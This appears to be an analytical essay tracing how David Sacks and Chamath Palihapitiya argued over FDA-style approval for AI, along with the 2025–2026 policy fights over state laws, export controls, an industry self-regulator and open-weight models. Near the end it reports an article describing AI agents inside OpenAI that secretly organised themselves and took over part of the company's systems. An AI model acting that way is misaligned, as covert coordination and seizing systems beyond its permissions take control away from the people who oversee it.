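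Evidence that political donors are more likely to win approvals comes from trade policy. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues examined companies' requests for exemption from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to succeed, while those that had donated to Democrats were less likely. Officials in a political office decided those requests on loose criteria. FDA reviewers are career scientists who must justify their decisions with trial data, so the finding is stronger evidence against a badly designed AI agency than against every possible one. Palihapitiya's insistence on an agency independent of politics is therefore important, but he said little about how to keep it independent.

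Sacks was right about how much it costs to develop a drug, but wrong about why. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) put the median at roughly $1 billion per drug, including failures and the cost of capital. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) used confidential company data and arrived at $2.6 billion. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data, around half of one percent of the lower estimate. A company with fewer than 500 employees and no approved product on the market can have the fee waived on its first application. Nearly all the expense is in research and testing, so Palihapitiya's claim that software tests would be cheap is the one that matters most for small firms.

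Small companies nevertheless do well in the drug industry. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021) found that companies with annual revenue under $500 million were developing more than 70 percent of the nearly 3,000 drugs in phase 3 trials. Companies with revenue under $100 million had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. The industry's counterparts to the two guys in a garage are Robert Swanson and Herbert Boyer, who founded Genentech in 1976 with $500 each. The company's scientists soon made human insulin in bacteria.

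Genentech licensed that insulin to Eli Lilly, a large drug company, which took it through approval in 1982. This arrangement is still common, and companies with revenue of at least $1 billion have accounted for more than half of the drugs approved since 2009. Approval has left room for small inventors but given them a strong reason to sell or license to a big company. Fortune (2026), answering a later version of Sacks's argument, objected that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true of the drug industry, but it doesn't address Sacks's concern about which companies get to compete.

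An AI start-up would also lack some of the protection that keeps small drug companies in business. Investors can wait ten years for a return on a drug because a patent on the molecule stops anyone else from selling it when it reaches the market. A software product has no such protection, and a competitor could copy its main feature while the product waits for review.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a closer comparison for software, although it has no general approval step. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17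 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators scrutinised most.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Both studies support Sacks on small firms, but compliance costs that a large company barely notices can be enough to explain the results without political favouritism.

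His prediction that other countries would overtake the United States is the least certain part of his argument. In the 1970s critics of the FDA complained of a "drug lag", because many medicines reached British patients years before American ones. Congress later gave the agency more money for reviewers, and *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012) found that it had become faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. Slow review did set the United States back, but the loss was reversible. Foreign AI companies that wanted American customers would have to pass the same review, although they could move ahead everywhere else. A delay of several weeks would matter little to a country whose companies lead by several months, but a delay of years would erase that lead.

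### A worked example: one review, two companies

To see how the same rule could affect companies of different sizes, suppose review costs each applicant $500,000 and takes four months. A start-up has $3 million in the bank, spends $150,000 a month and earns nothing until its product launches. A frontier lab has $20 billion, and its next model will bring in an extra $200 million of profit a month. The table adds the $500,000 to the cost of waiting, which is four months of spending for the start-up and four months of forgone profit for the lab.

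| Rule (illustrative) | Start-up's cost | Share of its cash | Lab's cost | Share of its cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $500,000 and waits four months | $1.1 million | 37% | About $800 million | 4% |
| Same, but the start-up pays no charge | $600,000 | 20% | About $800 million | 4% |
| Everyone pays $50,000 and waits one month | $200,000 | 7% | About $200 million | 1% |
| Only large developers pay $500,000 and wait four months | Nothing | 0% | About $800 million | 4% |

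Under the first rule, the lab loses over 700 times as much money as the start-up, but only the start-up is in danger. It began with enough cash for 20 months and now has less than 13 months' worth left to find customers, while the lab keeps selling its older models. Waiving the charge, as the FDA does for small firms, removes less than half of the start-up's burden, because most of it comes from the delay. If Palihapitiya was right that review would be cheap and take only weeks, the start-up would lose 7 percent of its cash, which it could survive.

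A size threshold would exempt the start-up entirely and give it a head start on the lab. It would also exempt the developer Palihapitiya was most worried about, a single person who releases a dangerous agent. Altman's version, based on a model's capabilities, would cover small companies with very capable models, and more of them as training became cheaper.

Reviewing the underlying model would avoid part of this conflict. Auto-GPT ran on OpenAI's models, so a review of those models, paid for by OpenAI, could have reduced the danger from thousands of small agents without making each developer apply. It would have done much less to stop a developer from downloading an open-weight model and removing its safeguards.

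## How the two men's positions changed by 2026

Open-weight models played only a small part in the April 2023 argument. By 2026 both men defended them and accused leading labs of using safety fears to hold back competitors. This position followed almost directly from Sacks's rebuttal. Palihapitiya had changed his position much more, and his statements explain only part of the change.

### State laws and the charge against Anthropic

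Sacks became the White House's AI and crypto adviser in 2025. That autumn, in All-In's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, he complained of a "regulatory frenzy" in the states, which had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year and passed 118 laws. California had just enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they handle safety and to report serious incidents. Sacks said the California law alone would not be so bad, but 50 different reporting systems would be a trap for start-ups.

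Palihapitiya called the state laws "really, really dumb" and wanted a complete moratorium on them while the federal government worked out a single set of rules. As an example, he blamed California's separate emissions standards for pushing car manufacturers towards losses. He said nobody in a state capital would reach as good an answer as the federal government or, apparently, Sacks (the automatic transcript garbles the name).

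A preference for federal rules fits Palihapitiya's 2023 case for a specialist national agency better than the moratorium does. In 2023 he doubted that Congress could write a workable AI law, and a moratorium would leave the country with few AI rules until Congress did. Sacks acknowledged that a moratorium in that summer's budget bill had already failed for lack of support in both parties.

In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for the state laws. He discussed this again in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), an interview with the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He had accused Altman of the same thing in 2023, but by 2025 he was a government official accusing a company that his government could regulate.

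Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. Altman had made a similar point in 2023, when he asked that regulation fall most heavily on the leading companies. The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's old worry about the founder in a dorm room, but a weaker one for open-weight models, because a start-up that builds on a large company's free model would still suffer if a rule blocked that model's release.

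### Hassett's "FDA drug" remark

In spring 2026 the White House was considering FDA-style approval for AI, prompted by Mythos, the Anthropic model that had completed the British institute's simulated network attack. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an executive order on future models that might create security vulnerabilities. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he wanted them "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". This followed the same principle as Palihapitiya's proposal but was narrower, since his covered any agent running on the open internet.

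The All-In hosts discussed the remark in their episode of 8 May. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March and now chaired the President's council of science advisers, called the idea fake news. He said that pre-release approval would solve a problem that did not exist. Palihapitiya did not say whether he still thought his 2023 proposal was right. He predicted that some form of oversight would come and blamed the industry's conduct. He also raised know-your-customer (KYC) checks, under which a provider must verify a customer's identity before serving them.

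KYC is a much lighter control than the one he had proposed. It vets the user, not the model, so a company could sell a dangerous model without any outside test as long as it knew the buyers. It also works only for models that stay on a provider's servers.

The "fake news" claim was wrong about what Hassett had said, but closer to the truth about what the administration would do. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". On 11 May Hassett denied that anyone wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). But the White House does seem to have considered the idea. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration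 was weighing both licensing and compulsory sharing of models before release, until the technology industry and other White House officials pushed back.

Sacks's claim that there was no problem to solve is harder to judge. Anthropic at first gave Mythos, the most worrying model of that spring, only to selected partners, without an official having to require it. This supports Sacks in Anthropic's case, but other developers may not do the same.

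Critics outside government used the FDA's own record to attack Hassett's comparison. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the agency approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. People die because of such delays, but nobody blames the regulator. The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". Government review takes up little of a drug's development time, so this contrast is weaker than it seems. The propranolol example also leaves out the FDA's successes, such as keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s. A stronger point in the article is that delaying an AI model would delay all of its many uses at once.

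### Control without an FDA

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. Sacks wrote the same day that the order was not an FDA for AI and "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, as the conservative media critics at NewsBusters reported in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

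Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare ran an analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which described the outcome as licensing in practice.

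These events were awkward for both men's 2023 arguments. The government had used the power to stop a product, as an approval regulator can, but without a required test that a developer could prepare for and pass. Export controls determine who may receive a technology, not whether it meets a safety standard. Sacks had warned that developers would come to depend on officials' discretion, and the administration he had served created much the same dependence without an FDA-style agency. Palihapitiya had hoped for specialist regulators independent of politics, but Anthropic faced a cabinet department.

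### The industry body that both men could accept

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. He based the idea on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The hosts discussed the plan in All-In's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026). Industry would fund the body, independent technical experts would run it, and the federal government would oversee it. Frontier labs would submit models 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a requirement. The experts would test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, update their tests every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

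Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the plan, and so did Jack Clark of Anthropic. Calacanis reminded his co-hosts that he had long favoured self-regulation. Sacks said, speaking only for himself, that he could potentially support it, because it would be "infinitely better" than a government agency that became a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He gave Hassabis five conditions:

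1. The body must represent the whole industry, including start-ups and open-source developers, and not only the three biggest labs.
2. It should review only models that advance the state of the art, and should not hold up lesser ones.
3. It should deal only with catastrophic risks, which for now means cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It should not police speech.
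4. It should be voluntary until it has proved that it works.
5. It must replace a new government regulator, not add to one.

This was a change from 2023, when Sacks said nobody would know what to test. In his third condition he names what to test, and in his fourth he accepts that review before release might one day be required.

The conditions also have weaknesses. Sacks suggested that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and perhaps Mira Murati, whose company had just launched an open-weight platform, could keep the body honest. Three of the four run very large companies, so including them would do more to balance one group of incumbents against another than to protect newcomers. The second condition would exempt a model that only matches the best one available. If the best model is closed and the new one is open-weight, the new one adds a risk even if it is no more capable,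 because nobody can withdraw it.

The fifth condition is hard to reconcile with the FINRA model. Friedberg told listeners that FINRA answers to committees of Congress, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it directly and must approve most changes to its rules. A FINRA for AI would therefore need a federal agency with enough expertise to check its work, but Sacks supported the plan largely to avoid having such an agency.

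Sacks feared that Anthropic would treat the SRO as an "opening bid" for what Amodei had called an FAA for AI. He said that the FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft design and three to five to approve major changes to an old one, while AI companies release new versions every couple of months. Those delays would apply if AI rules copied aviation rules literally, but an AI agency might not need that long, since Hassabis's plan had a review period of 30 days.

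Palihapitiya said the proposal "makes a ton of sense" and that the industry should proceed with it. He expected large sums to go to both political parties to secure rules that would let a handful of companies "pull the ladder up", and he thought an industry standard could prevent this by making federal oversight less necessary. The plan resembles his 2023 scheme, including his belief that rival labs could agree on tests, but he now wanted the industry in charge instead of a government agency.

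### Cloud companies, Chinese models and the defence of open source

Palihapitiya's criticism of the labs grew sharper over the summer. In a June episode he accused their leaders of "evasiveness and immaturity" and said their talk of doom had damaged public trust. According to Asianet Newsable, he expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to benefit. They could present themselves as the safer providers and persuade governments to require KYC checks, monitoring and audit trails, which smaller cloud companies could not afford. He warned that the result would be an oligopoly.

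In 2023 he had said the same three companies should check for government approval and refuse to host unapproved agents. His 2026 warning is a fair criticism of that plan. It also applies to the KYC checks he had raised in May, which he now counted among the rules that would favour the largest firms.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a blind test of web programming. Some in Washington called for limits on such models. Palihapitiya answered on the podcast that the American stock market would crash if the government stopped companies from using open models. According to Bu Shuqing of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), he argued that a company such as Coca-Cola would have to pay 50 to 100 times as much for AI as its foreign competitors, so its profits would shrink and investors would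 mark down its shares. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI would lose value too, because their revenue would depend on protection that worked in only one country. Sacks called Anthropic's lobbying for such protection disgusting.

The size of the effect depends on the share of a company's costs that goes to AI, which his argument leaves out. If a firm spends 0.1 percent of its costs on open models, a hundredfold price rise would add almost 10 percent to its costs, a serious blow. A firm that already pays for closed models would be unaffected, and many others would use less AI instead of paying the full increase. The prediction of a general crash is therefore hard to believe, but the narrower claim that a ban would raise costs for American users to the benefit of a few American suppliers is sound. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter that week against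 "premature" limits on open-weight models, but Anthropic did not.

On 30 August Palihapitiya shared an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about AI agents inside OpenAI that had secretly organised themselves over three months and taken over part of the company's systems. His post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used…* (2026), opens with "BUYER BEWARE". He predicts that people will use this "extremely meticulous article" to begin "Phase2" of shutting down open source, by arguing that if labs cannot control closed models, open ones must be worse. He did not dispute Patel's evidence. In 2023 he had wanted review before release because agents might do harm, but he responded to this detailed account of agents out of control by warning about the political reaction. He also did not rebut the argument he predicted, which has some force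 because a developer can at least shut down a closed model.

### The dispute over Amodei's slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most capable models. On 12 September Palihapitiya posted one sentence from it, "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026), he added that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The quoted sentence mentions neither open source nor Anthropic. Palihapitiya inferred a motive from a likely effect, and his two-line post does not explain the inference.

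The inference has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's dangers worse. Amodei defends a common slowdown on the same ground, arguing that no single lab can hold back alone. Karpf thought that leaving a few companies unregulated in an outright race would produce the worst outcomes, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic's commercial interest can therefore just as well be an argument for independent regulation. Altman and Musk, who compete with Anthropic, also responded favourably. They would have had little reason to help a rival concentrate power, although all three might gain from rules that hampered open models.

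Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks argued the two labs were themselves the frontier, so they could avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to create it. He rejected an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them form a cartel, and an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. A company may pause on its own, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so labs that followed his advice together could need the exemption he rejected.

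Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring official permission or advance testing. But it applies after the harm has occurred, which was Palihapitiya's objection in 2023 to relying on prosecution, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

A few days later Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that he suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had set off the new calls for reform. In November Amodei proposed legislation for frontier labs, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build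 its successor. Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too. Like Altman's 2023 plan, it would put its direct burden on the companies asking for it.

### Explanations for Palihapitiya's shift

Palihapitiya cites the labs' conduct, the price of closed models, and the danger that rich companies will buy favourable rules as reasons for his current views. But his reasons for no longer arguing for a government agency mostly have to be inferred.

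New evidence can explain some of the change. Open-weight models in 2023 were far behind GPT-4, so users would have lost little under a rule that held them back. By July 2026 a free model could beat the leading closed ones at some tasks, and Palihapitiya has stressed the money this saves. But the evidence of danger had also grown, which by his 2023 reasoning should have strengthened the case for review.

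He may also see himself as opposing something different from what he proposed. In 2023 he wanted a neutral agency, and in 2026 he was attacking rules he believed the labs were designing for themselves. He came close to saying so in July, when he talked about pulling up the ladder. But lab support alone does not make him oppose a plan, since he and the heads of several labs endorsed Hassabis's. His position depends more clearly on whether a rule would restrict open models. His own 2023 scheme would have restricted them, because no American host could have run an unapproved agent built on an open model.

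Political alignment may have influenced Palihapitiya, but he has not given it as a reason. In June 2024 he and Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco, and his 2025 comments showed great confidence in the administration's judgement. The episode of 8 May 2026 came after Hassett's remark but before Hassett retreated from it, when the White House had no single position to follow, and Palihapitiya took neither side.

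His investments are consistent with his politics. Social Capital was an early backer of Groq, whose chips run open-weight models for paying customers, and Palihapitiya founded 8090, which uses AI to write business software. In autumn 2025 he said that 8090 had moved much of its work to an earlier Kimi model running on Groq because it was cheaper and performed better than closed models. Limits on Chinese open models would therefore raise his company's costs. Groq may matter less since December 2025, when Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its leaders.

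Such an interest does not establish a motive, for Amodei or for Palihapitiya. Palihapitiya made his 2023 proposal even though it threatened the tiny start-ups he was then thinking of funding. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor who says he is proud to back the company, has also warned that the safety rules it favours could create an oligopoly.
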